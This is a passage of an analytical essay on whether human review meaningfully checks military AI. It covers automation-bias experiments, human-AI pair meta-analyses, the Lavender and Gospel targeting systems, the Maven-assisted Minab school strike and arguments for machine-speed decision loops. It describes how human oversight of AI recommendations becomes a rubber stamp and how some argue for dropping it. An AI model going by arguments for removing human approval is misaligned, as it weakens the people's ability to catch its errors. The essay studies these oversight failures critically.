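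Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training probably helped, but they say they cannot prove it. All the cadets had military training, so there were no untrained cadets to compare them with. The cadets were also much better at the task, and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had come into wide use. The adjusted figures account for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they cannot account for every difference between a cadet and a student in another country.

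The bottom row of the table is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But each participant had five of the easier rounds used for this row, and about 45 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 rounds with advice for the public and 520 for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues report totals of 1,592 and 516, so they seem to have counted nearly all the rounds with advice, including those where the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who answered correctly, and kept that answer after the AI agreed, would then count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the row does not show that cadets and the public are equally averse to good advice.

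This problem affects the finding about wrong advice less. In a task with two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right. The cadets' first answers were probably right more often, so wrong advice could have misled them more often, yet they abandoned fewer correct answers.

The cadets also paid attention to how the adviser was described. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly had extensive testing and training, and in 4.6 per cent when it was supposedly still being tested and trained. Kahn and colleagues treat this as good judgment. It usually would be, but in this experiment both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often, so the description didn't show which was more accurate. An officer who trusts a system because it has passed its tests is trusting the people who tested it, and Patriot's testers had known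 about misclassifications that nobody fixed.

Kahn and colleagues also worry about the opposite error, rejecting a machine's correct answer, and give the crew of the Vincennes as an example. Their claim that Aegis had identified an airliner is an overstatement, because Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type.

### Pairs that do worse than one partner

An official who promises a human in the loop usually implies that a person and a machine together will make fewer mistakes than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

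On average, the pairs did worse than the better partner working alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores. Statisticians usually call a gap of that size small. The pairs did clearly better than people working alone, by 0.64.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one set of experiments that used the same kind of screen and an AI of the same accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. They hypothesise,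 plausibly, that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI.

The people judging hotel reviews were far more accurate with the AI than without it, and a better AI would probably have helped them more. Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that better AI models may lead to poorer outcomes therefore doesn't follow from the split. But as AI improves, the gap between the human-AI pair and the AI alone can grow.

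The age of the experiments might also matter. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss has reappeared with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find and read experiments on generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (0.53), but in the 171 results where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, pairs did worse than the better partner (−0.35).

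People who want autonomous weapons could use these numbers to argue for removing the person from the loop. The US Navy already does this for one task, launching F/A-18s from carriers by catapult. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how pilots keep their hands off the stick during the launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they do. According to the flight manual, pilots should "attempt to remain out of the loop" while closely monitoring the launch.

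A defender of human approval would answer that catapult launches are nearly all the same, and that people are there for the unusual case. The evidence that people help in unusual cases is weaker than one might expect. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues that used examples unlike those the AI had learned from. On three difficult tasks, people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. A stronger answer is that the reviews measure average performance, and most people would accept a somewhat lower average if it meant fewer deaths from mistaken attacks.

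### A reviewer who catches three errors in ten

An invented example shows how both sides can be right. An AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 30 per cent of the errors, and rejects 5 per cent of the 90 correct recommendations. She approves 7 wrong recommendations and rejects 4.5 correct ones. The last column shows the results for a better reviewer, who catches 80 per cent of the errors.

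| | No reviewer | Catches 30% | Catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations approved | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Sound recommendations discarded | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Right decisions out of 100 | 90 | 88.5 | 93.5 |

The weaker reviewer and the AI together make fewer right decisions than the AI alone, which matches the average result Vaccaro and colleagues found. She prevents three wrong approvals but also rejects 4.5 sound recommendations, so she is worth having if a wrong approval is more than one and a half times as bad as rejecting a sound recommendation. That is surely true when the recommendations are houses to bomb, but when they are incoming missiles to shoot down, rejecting a sound one may also kill people.

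If two reviewers with the same abilities made their mistakes independently, adding the second would reduce wrong approvals to 4.9 and raise discarded good recommendations to about 8.8. If both look at the same misleading screen, they will tend to miss the same errors, and wrong approvals could stay close to 7.

Suppose the AI improves until only one recommendation in 100 is wrong. For every 100 recommendations, the first reviewer, working as before, prevents an average of 0.3 wrong approvals and discards about five good recommendations. She may do worse than that, because after seeing 99 sound recommendations she has some reason to expect the next one to be sound. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

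In all these versions a person approves every recommendation that goes ahead, so an official could truthfully say there is a human in the loop. How much protection this gives depends on the catch rate, which can't be inferred from the phrase.

### Remedies

Some of the best evidence supports making people think before they see the machine's answer. In 2021 the computer scientists Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to click to see it. Together, these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received the advice with an explanation. They also liked the designs less, and the most effective designs got the lowest ratings. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that also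 favours designs that make people check the advice independently.

Independent checking requires time and a separate source of information. A reviewer with half an hour and data from another sensor can do it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and almost no other information, so requiring them to record their own judgment first might only have made them guess.

Explanations look less promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither an explanation nor a statement of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In their 2026 update, people improved more on their own performance when the AI provided an explanation, but this finding comes from comparing different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways.

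Dividing the work between a person and an AI may help more than having the person check all of it. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In those three, the human-AI pairs did slightly better than the better partner alone, but there were too few results to rule out chance. In the 2026 update, pairs that divided the work did significantly better than pairs that did not, though the same caution about comparing experiments applies.

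*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested attention in a military simulation. It put 25 students, most of them in officer training or with military service, in charge of a convoy crossing hostile territory. Each student supervised three drones through computer-simulated operators and watched several large screens while a camera tracked the student's eyes. If the student did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the system showed a message or a flashing box. Each student did one run with these cues and one without, and was scored on the convoy's condition, the time taken and the reporting of late strikes.

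Scores were significantly higher with the cues. But the gain appeared only among students who did the run without cues first. Those who had the cues first scored about the same in both runs. Jei and colleagues suggest that the first group benefited from practice as well as from the cues.

The results fit that explanation quite well. Suppose practice adds five points to anyone's second run, and the cues add five points to whichever run has them. Students who get the cues second gain ten points, while students who get them first gain five from practice but lose five when the cues disappear, so their scores stay level. The cues would then help everybody. But they may help only people who already know the task, and 25 students are too few to tell which is true. The cues did not significantly change how quickly students made their first decision after an interruption, and 88 per cent of students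 said they had not noticed them.

The experiment also did not test a machine that made mistakes, since the system flashed when a drone had really been destroyed. Software that highlights whatever it classifies as important would have drawn the Patriot crews' attention to the missile that did not exist.

The evidence on training is mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until they could do it almost without effort. Their performance then did not decline over a long watch. This kind of training suits targets that always look the same, but an enemy will try to vary how its targets look. Another experiment, summarised in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), put teams of three people and an AI agent in charge of a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Teams that had practised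 communicating and dealing with failures of the automation communicated better and trusted each other more than teams with basic training, but they did not perform better. The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit to performance.

### From students to combat

The vigilance results probably carry over best to military use, because the problem first appeared among trained airmen on real patrols and Mackworth then reproduced it in a laboratory. The figures for automation bias are less certain to apply. The cadets' survey took about 12 minutes, no lives were at stake, and the time limits were short, though the shortest review times reported for real targets are not much longer. Half of the advice was also wrong. No army would knowingly use a system that inaccurate, and people may check a more accurate one less.

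Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, one of the remedies that Buçinca and her colleagues tested. An officer who sees the machine's recommendation first has no answer of his own to defend, so he may accept errors more often than the cadets did.

There are reasons to expect better results from soldiers, too. In the 2026 update, participants hired through online task sites gained less from AI than others did. Kahn argues that armed forces can manage automation bias better than companies can, because they control who uses a system and how those users train, and have decades of experience with automation. The cadets' results are consistent with this. But the US Army had the same control over its Patriot crews and was still seeing similar errors in tests in 2017.

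An army could measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes by inserting known errors into an exercise, but this would be slow at realistic error rates. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong and an officer reviews 50 a day, the officer will see only three or four errors in a week. To estimate a catch rate of about 30 per cent to within ten percentage points, the testers would need about 80 errors, which means reviewing about 8,000 recommendations. They could insert more errors, but the officers would soon notice and start checking more carefully than they would in a war.

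## Target lists made with AI: approval at the end of the process

In late 2023, an Israeli intelligence officer approved targets in Gaza that software had picked. He went through dozens of people a day and spent about 20 seconds on each. The officer, whom +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) calls B., said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". He was still in the loop by Human Rights Watch's definition, because the bombing went ahead only after a person had approved the target.

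Software of this kind is a decision-support system, so the important question is how much it has settled before a person sees the result. Before a strike, an air force has to gather data, decide whether a building or a person is a lawful target, locate the target, estimate how many civilians the strike would kill, choose a weapon and give the order. Software can now do much of the work in every step except giving the order.

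### From a score to a strike

Israel used two such systems after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggests buildings as targets, and Lavender rates people. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call investigated both systems, relying on unnamed intelligence officers.

Gospel greatly increased the supply of targets. In +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, says the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 Gospel produced 100 in a day. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. A source who worked in the army's target division said there was "no time to delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged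 staff by how many targets they produced. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military said Gospel helped it find enemies quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but that critics called the system unproven at best.

The daily totals do not show how many targets came from Gospel. In the first five days, about half of the targets were what the army called "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Sources said the army hit these mainly to pressure Hamas through civilians, which was a policy that people chose.

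According to the six officers who described Lavender, its developers gave it data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The program learned what these people had in common and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Anyone above a threshold became a suspected militant, and the number of suspects peaked at 37,000. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that Lavender had correctly identified 90 per cent of them. After that, the sources said, officers could adopt its lists without looking at the intelligence behind them.

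B. used his 20 seconds to check that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed wings have no women. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when the target entered his family home. For a strike on a junior militant, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths and used unguided bombs to save the expensive ones. Sometimes the man was no longer at home when the bomb fell.

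Checking the target's sex would catch the mistake if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to a son, a brother or some other man. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, that would be 3,700 people, and B.'s check would have passed any who were men.

That number is only a rough guide, because the error rate depends on the threshold. B. said that the army lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, and any useful scoring system will make more mistakes among people with lower scores. In an invented example, 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 10 per cent of them are civilians. Lowering it adds 5,000 people, of whom 30 per cent are civilians. The list now contains 2,500 civilians among 15,000 people, or about 17 per cent, but the officers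 still have a test result of 10 per cent. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers also said that their training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A test that counted such people as correct results would not have included them in the error rate.

### What the Israeli military says

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects this account. It says that Lavender is a database for organising existing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that neither system selects targets. It last updated its statement in October 2026.

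| Step | According to +972's sources | According to the IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Lavender scores almost everyone in Gaza | Lavender connects existing information about members of armed groups |
| Deciding that someone is a target | Officers treat a high score almost as an order | An analyst examines the evidence, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve |
| Estimating civilian deaths | Fixed limits for whole classes of target | A separate assessment for each strike |
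| Approving the strike | Permission follows from the score, the check that the target is male and the limit on civilian deaths | An operational commander decides, after considering legal and other advice |

The IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, whereas the sources describe what they did, so both could be partly right. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) also finds some agreement between the two accounts, and argues that the legal and ethical issue is what happens after the machine's initial screening. But the accounts conflict directly on civilian deaths, because an army cannot assess each strike individually and also apply one limit to every target in a class.

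The sources are anonymous and disagree about some things. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Others said the army began to accept Lavender's lists automatically at about that time. If both dates are right, the worst practices may have overlapped only briefly. Still, these officers were describing their own work, some of it to their own discredit, and it is hard to dismiss their account of the short check just because a rule forbade it.

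### Maven and the school in Minab

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares plans for strikes. It uses Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Because Maven is not itself a weapon, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons do not fully cover it.

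The United States and Israel began their war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Manson's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, 2026). On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name any system (DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). In April he told reporters that "humans are always in the loop in this process" (The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*).

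On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157 deaths. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall built sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the compound. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it.

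The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but officials described the findings to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports from that account that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed a military facility. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

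In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision on the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The evidence differs considerably from one part of the story to another.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Central Command used AI to sort data, and people made the final decisions | Official statements about the whole campaign |
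| The AI included Maven and Claude, which helped generate and rank targets | News reporting |
| The database was out of date, and staff expected Maven to notice such problems | Officials' accounts of the unpublished inquiry |
| Maven recommended the school site as a target | Bloomberg's reporting, as EconoTimes describes it |
| A person approved this particular strike | Inference from Cooper's general statements, and Petraeus's belief |
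| The person who approved it had time to discover the school | Unknown |

Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated data. They are right about the data, but if the officials who spoke to Bloomberg are also right, Central Command's staff were counting on the software to catch errors that its maker thought someone else was responsible for catching. A final approver could easily have assumed that either the staff or the software had checked for them.

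### Options that never reach the screen

Critics of late approval make three main arguments. One is that the software has narrowed the choices before anyone decides. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), by two researchers at the US National Defense University, argues that people keep the authority to decide but use it on information that AI has already ranked, framed and filtered. The paper sets out five levels to show how this changes as machines become more autonomous.

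| Level | What the AI does | Where people exercise judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations | In the decision itself |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts results | In the decision, but among options the AI has framed |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | In watching and stepping in |
| 4. Conditional | Chooses and acts within a set mission | In design and authorisation beforehand |
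| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex surroundings | In strategy and policy, away from the action |

They use "compression" to mean that people have less time and room to deliberate at the moment of action, while more of the important judgments move to an earlier stage. They think more autonomy is dangerous only when people become passive or nobody is clearly responsible.

News reports suggest that Maven is at level 2. Lavender is harder to place. By the IDF's description, it is at level 1. By the sources' description, people made the important judgments in advance, as at level 4, when they chose the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths, even though an officer still approved each name. The same program can therefore be at very different levels depending on how an army uses it.

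If software narrows 400 possible targets to 20, an officer can reject any of the 20, but she does not see the other 380, one of which might be a better target with no civilians nearby. The screen also may not show waiting as an option.

Staff officers have always narrowed the options for their commanders, who would otherwise have too much information to handle, so narrowing alone is a weak objection to target lists made with AI. But a commander can ask the officer who drew up a list what she left out and why. Software needs some equivalent, such as a way to see the candidates it ranked just below the cut-off.

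Annett and Giordano are more original when they warn that, after a strike, an army may judge the results using the same data that led to the attack. Suppose Lavender marks a man because of his phone, the air force bombs the house, and the phone goes silent. The record would look like a success even if the man had given the phone to his brother. This feedback loop cannot correct the error. Annett and Giordano call the effects of AI on people's thinking "measurable" but give no measurements, so their levels are best read as a way to look for problems.

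### Too many targets, too little time

The second argument is that the review is a formality because officers have too little time and too many people to check. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours, so one officer could do it in 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, or about a month's work for 77 officers.

That is a lot of work, but Kochavi said the army's target division had hundreds of officers and soldiers. A longer check may well have been possible, at least for many of the names. A source who defended the short check told +972 that with a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". The Patriot crew of 2003 had about a minute because they believed a missile was coming at them. The army had no such deadline for a man asleep at home, although he might leave in the morning. Its checks lasted 20 seconds mostly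 because of how many people it wanted to bomb and how much staff time it was willing to use to check them.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that the hurry probably came from a mixture of automation bias, tired analysts and pressure to produce targets. B. described that pressure, saying that his superiors shouted at the staff to bring more targets when the supply ran low.

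An essay in the US Army War College's War Room (2026) predicts that people working with very fast systems will start to approve decisions in bundles, defer too much to the AI and change its settings without permission. Something like this had already happened in Gaza. One source said when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord". He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to make.

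The count from Iran is weaker evidence, because a thousand strikes in a day do not show that anybody rushed. Staff can review planned targets long before the first day of a war, and about 63 officers could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The order for an overwhelming first assault reportedly cut the time for finalising targets, which is much more relevant.

### What the model weighed

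The neuroscientist Uri Maoz made the third argument in MIT Technology Review in April 2026. He thinks the debate about keeping humans in the loop is a comforting distraction, because a person who approves an AI system's recommendation cannot know what factors went into it. He calls this an "intention gap". *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply on the website LessWrong, says the Minab strike came close to what Maoz had warned about.

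Minab seems a poor example of this. The database reportedly misidentified the site as a Revolutionary Guard building, so even a system that showed all its reasoning would have recommended it on that basis. Public satellite images showed a sports field beside the school. The approver needed a recent photograph more than an explanation of how the model worked.

Lavender fits Maoz's argument better. In a 2021 book, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit described a similar machine and gave examples of signs that might raise a person's score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. People would choose the first signs, and the machine would later find others. Nobody has confirmed that Lavender used the signs in the book. But if it did, the war would have made them less reliable, because civilians who flee their homes also change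 addresses and lose their phones. An officer who sees only a score of 87 cannot tell whether it comes from contact with a Hamas commander or from three moves in a month.

A written explanation may not solve this. A language model can draft a sensible legal justification for a strike that leaves out what put the target near the top of the list. The reviewer is then checking the justification, and may approve a bad target because the justification is good.

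People's reasons are also hard to know. An analyst may cite a man's phone calls as grounds for suspicion when his real motive is anger over a friend's death. B. made this point when he said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". An army can also test a system without understanding it, by comparing its results with those of careful investigations. Testing is probably the best answer to Maoz where conditions stay the same. It is much weaker in a war that changes how people behave, and an officer cannot tell from good average accuracy whether the system is right about a particular man.

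### Nine roles for a person

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) examines how rules place people in automated decisions, mostly outside war. It finds that lawmakers often require a human without saying what role that person should play. The table lists the paper's nine possible roles, and the last two columns apply them to the two accounts of Lavender.

| Role | What the person is there to do | An approver with 20 seconds | An analyst following the IDF's rules |
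|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for unusual cases or counter bias | Only if the target is a woman | Yes, if other evidence is available |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Hardly, because a failure would look like any other name | Partly |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | No | Yes |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as a human being and not as data | In name only | To some extent |
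| Accountability | Answer for the result | Could take the blame | Shares it with the commander |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | Yes | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the system down | By 20 seconds | Yes |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | No sign of this | No sign of this |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people who use it | Yes, by passing on the name | Yes |

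The short check thus mainly fills the roles that need no judgment. Cooper promises that humans make the final decisions but does not say which role he means, though most listeners would probably think of the corrective one.

Crootof and colleagues point out that someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who gives reasons must understand the decision but doesn't have to be able to change it. Someone who is there to absorb blame needs neither ability. They think it may be fair to hold a person responsible for the final decision if that person has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. B. may have had the power to say no, but by his account he had almost no information and very little time.

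The dignitary role is the hardest to judge. Crootof and colleagues say that a missile has no particular claim to a human decision before a defence system shoots it down. On some views a person does have such a claim, which may be why many people find a target list more disturbing than an automatic gun on a ship. In civilian life, a human decision-maker can also hear a person's objections. People on a target list get no hearing, so if the dignitary role means anything here, it must mean that someone seriously examines the evidence about each person.

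A civilian example offers some support for human review. Michigan used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. When it worked alone, 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a human reviewer was involved. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the reviewers seem to have prevented many false accusations. Even so, a 44 per cent error rate would be unacceptable for bombing.

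### People at the other stages

Defenders of these systems say that critics focus too much on a single click of approval. The IDF says that the person who identifies a target is never the one who decides to strike it, and that the commander's decision also draws on legal and humanitarian advice. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) likewise finds that human judgment is still central to targeting in the war with Iran, and treats the idea that AI has removed people from the loop as a persistent misunderstanding.

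In +972's own account, people chose the threshold for targeting, the limit on civilian deaths, the bombs and the policy of striking men at home, so any account in which a machine runs the war needs correcting. Several of these choices probably killed more civilians than Lavender's mistakes did, because even when Lavender identified a militant correctly, the bomb that struck him at home could also kill his family.

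But many stages protect people only if some of the stages use separate information. At Minab, several people may have looked at the target, and each could have been relying on the same old database entry. The analyst who had noticed the changes was also a human in the process, but the system had no way to pass what the analyst knew to the people choosing targets.

The other defence is that AI may do better than rushed human work. RUSI accepts that software could in theory make analysts much more accurate by combining many kinds of intelligence about a target. Minab gives this idea some support, because a program that compared the database with recent images might have spotted the playground. Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag what human reviewers may have missed. These tools will also make errors. Military Times cites Pentagon data showing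 that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. A program can still be a useful second check even if it isn't reliable enough to choose targets.

Whether the AI is an improvement also depends on what the army would have done without it. Before the war, Israel did not routinely track junior militants, and officers went through a long process to confirm each of the few dozen senior commanders it might attack in their homes. The army could hardly have examined 37,000 people by hand in a few weeks, so without Lavender it would probably have bombed fewer of them in their homes. Suppose careful officers choose 50 targets and get 10 per cent wrong, while a machine chooses 5,000 and gets 5 per cent wrong. The machine's error rate is half as high, but it puts 250 wrong people on the list instead of 5.

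Better records could settle much of this argument. Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human checks for decisions above a set level of risk, outputs that people can understand, and logs that others can audit. A log could show how long each reviewer spent on a target, which evidence they opened, and how often they rejected a target. The IDF's statement gives none of these figures for Lavender or Gospel, and by late October 2026 the Pentagon had not released its inquiry into Minab.

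## Using AI to run the OODA loop faster

Admiral Cooper praised AI in the war with Iran mostly for its speed, which the Pentagon had been planning for years to achieve. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's programme for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across all the armed services. The Pentagon later renamed it CJADC2, adding a "C" for "combined" to include allies.

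The Pentagon's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides command into "sense" (collecting data from every service and sharing it), "make sense" (working out what is happening and what the enemy will do next) and "act" (making a decision, passing it on and carrying it out). According to the strategy, AI will "help accelerate the commander's decision cycle", partly because machines will process sensor data and send it straight to other machines. American forces could then "act inside an adversary's decision cycle". General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the programme was about "dramatically increasing the speed of information sharing and decision making", according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's JADC2 strategy focuses on approach* (2022).

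Getting inside an opponent's decision cycle is Boyd's idea, and *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* describes his OODA loop as the basis of the programme, though the summary never mentions it. The summary gives no figures for how much faster commanders would become, and no evidence that the faster side wins. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, said AI could also make commanders' decisions better and more accurate.

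### When the person becomes the slow step

RSIS's *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), a commentary by Michael Raska, gives the example of Ukraine, where AI can process drone footage in seconds that people might need hours to go through. Suppose the search takes three hours, an officer then takes five minutes to decide, and an armed drone takes twenty minutes to reach the target, for a total of 205 minutes. If AI cuts the search to a few seconds, the cycle takes about 25 minutes. The officer still takes five minutes, but that is now 20 per cent of the total instead of 2 per cent.

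The Cipher Brief bases the strongest case for speed on this effect. AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but as long as a person has to decide, the cycle can't go faster than that person. A rival willing to let the machine decide would be orders of magnitude faster.

In the drone example, the rival would need 20 minutes instead of 25, because its drone still has to fly there. The argument is much stronger for cyberattacks, which involve no flight time, and The Cipher Brief starts with those. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. A defender who takes two days to review each repair will often be too late. The Cipher Brief acknowledges that repairing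 an isolated computer differs from a lethal strike, and calls for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones.

A person can also fall behind because there are too many decisions. In the War Room essay where they predicted bundled approvals, Hill and Gerras compare the officer to a worker at a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. If ten requests a minute reach someone who can judge six, 240 are waiting after an hour, and a new one will wait 40 minutes, by which time the target may have moved. A second officer could clear the queue, but Hill and Gerras think that in the worst battles everybody would need help at once. They regard AI that can kill without human approval as "probably inevitable".

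The Cipher Brief says that America's adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States is, but it names no country that has dropped human approval. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, gives some evidence of interest, citing researchers in the Chinese army's newspaper who expect AI to automate the loop for autonomous weapons. The researchers also stress training and the links between people and machines, and a newspaper article doesn't show that any such weapon is in service. If two governments each remove people from the loop because the other might, both could end up with systems that neither wanted.

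The Cipher Brief also admits that a reviewer who only signs off delays an army without adding protection. It cites Lavender, as well as a case that involved neither AI nor haste. Microsoft had engineers in China maintain cloud systems for the US government, and hired Americans as "digital escorts" to enter the changes for them. The escorts often did not understand what they were entering. The Cipher Brief recommends either slowing or narrowing a system until people can properly review its work, or acknowledging that it is autonomous and controlling it accordingly.

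### From a dogfight to a war

Boyd's loop began with two pilots in similar aircraft, each trying to shoot the other down. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues that the model applies poorly to larger conflicts. Talk of outpacing the enemy's loop encourages commanders to assume that the enemy thinks as they do and has similar information. A headquarters also contains many people whose loops run at different speeds and depend on one another. If one person relies on a false report, the others may act on it too, and hurrying leaves less time to notice the error.

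Daniels adds that the best moment to act may not be the earliest. Troops lying in ambush who fire as soon as a computer spots the first truck will let the rest of the convoy escape. INSS similarly argues that in influence campaigns, people's beliefs and friendships change at their own pace, however fast a headquarters runs its decision cycle.

Critics had made many of these points about the loop before AI was involved. The Pentagon's summary partly addresses the one about scale, because it does not put the whole force into one loop. Junior commanders are meant to understand their superior's aims well enough to act alone when communications fail. Some of Daniels's technical doubts, such as those about image recognition, have also become dated since 2021. The objection about timing still applies, because even a machine that worked perfectly could act too soon.

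### Can a machine orient?

Johnson objects to automating the loop on different grounds. He accepts that machine learning is good at observation tasks such as sorting satellite images and collecting public information. But it finds patterns in past data, and he thinks it lacks what Boyd meant by orientation, the experience and culture a commander uses to interpret a new situation. For example, two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, so a program meant to advise on one would have to learn from simulations.

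Some questions also have no answer in the data. Johnson describes an AI assistant that NATO and Johns Hopkins University were developing to help decide which wounded people to treat first. Records of past injuries can help it predict who will die without treatment, but they can't determine whether a wounded civilian should have the same priority as a wounded soldier.

Johnson's conclusion that AI cannot reliably complement human judgment in command, let alone replace it, is too strong. He was writing in July 2022 about programs that did narrow tasks, and newer models can suggest several explanations of an unfamiliar event and revise them when more information arrives. Human advisers also depend on simulations and analogies when they think about nuclear war, because no living general has fought one. His point about values has held up better, because somebody has to choose the machine's goals.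 Little is known yet about how the newer models affect the officers who use them. The US Army has tried generative AI in planning and command exercises for several years, but Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call its true impact on human decision-making "unexplored".

Raska shares Johnson's worry about orientation, and is more cautious in his April 2025 policy paper than in his commentary three months earlier. He expects a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of varying reliability reinterpret every event before a person hears of it. Suppose one program identifies a vehicle, a second identifies its unit, and a third predicts what that unit will do. If each is right 90 per cent of the time when the one before it was right, all three are right only about 73 per cent of the time. An officer who sees "90 per cent" beside the last prediction will trust it too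 much.

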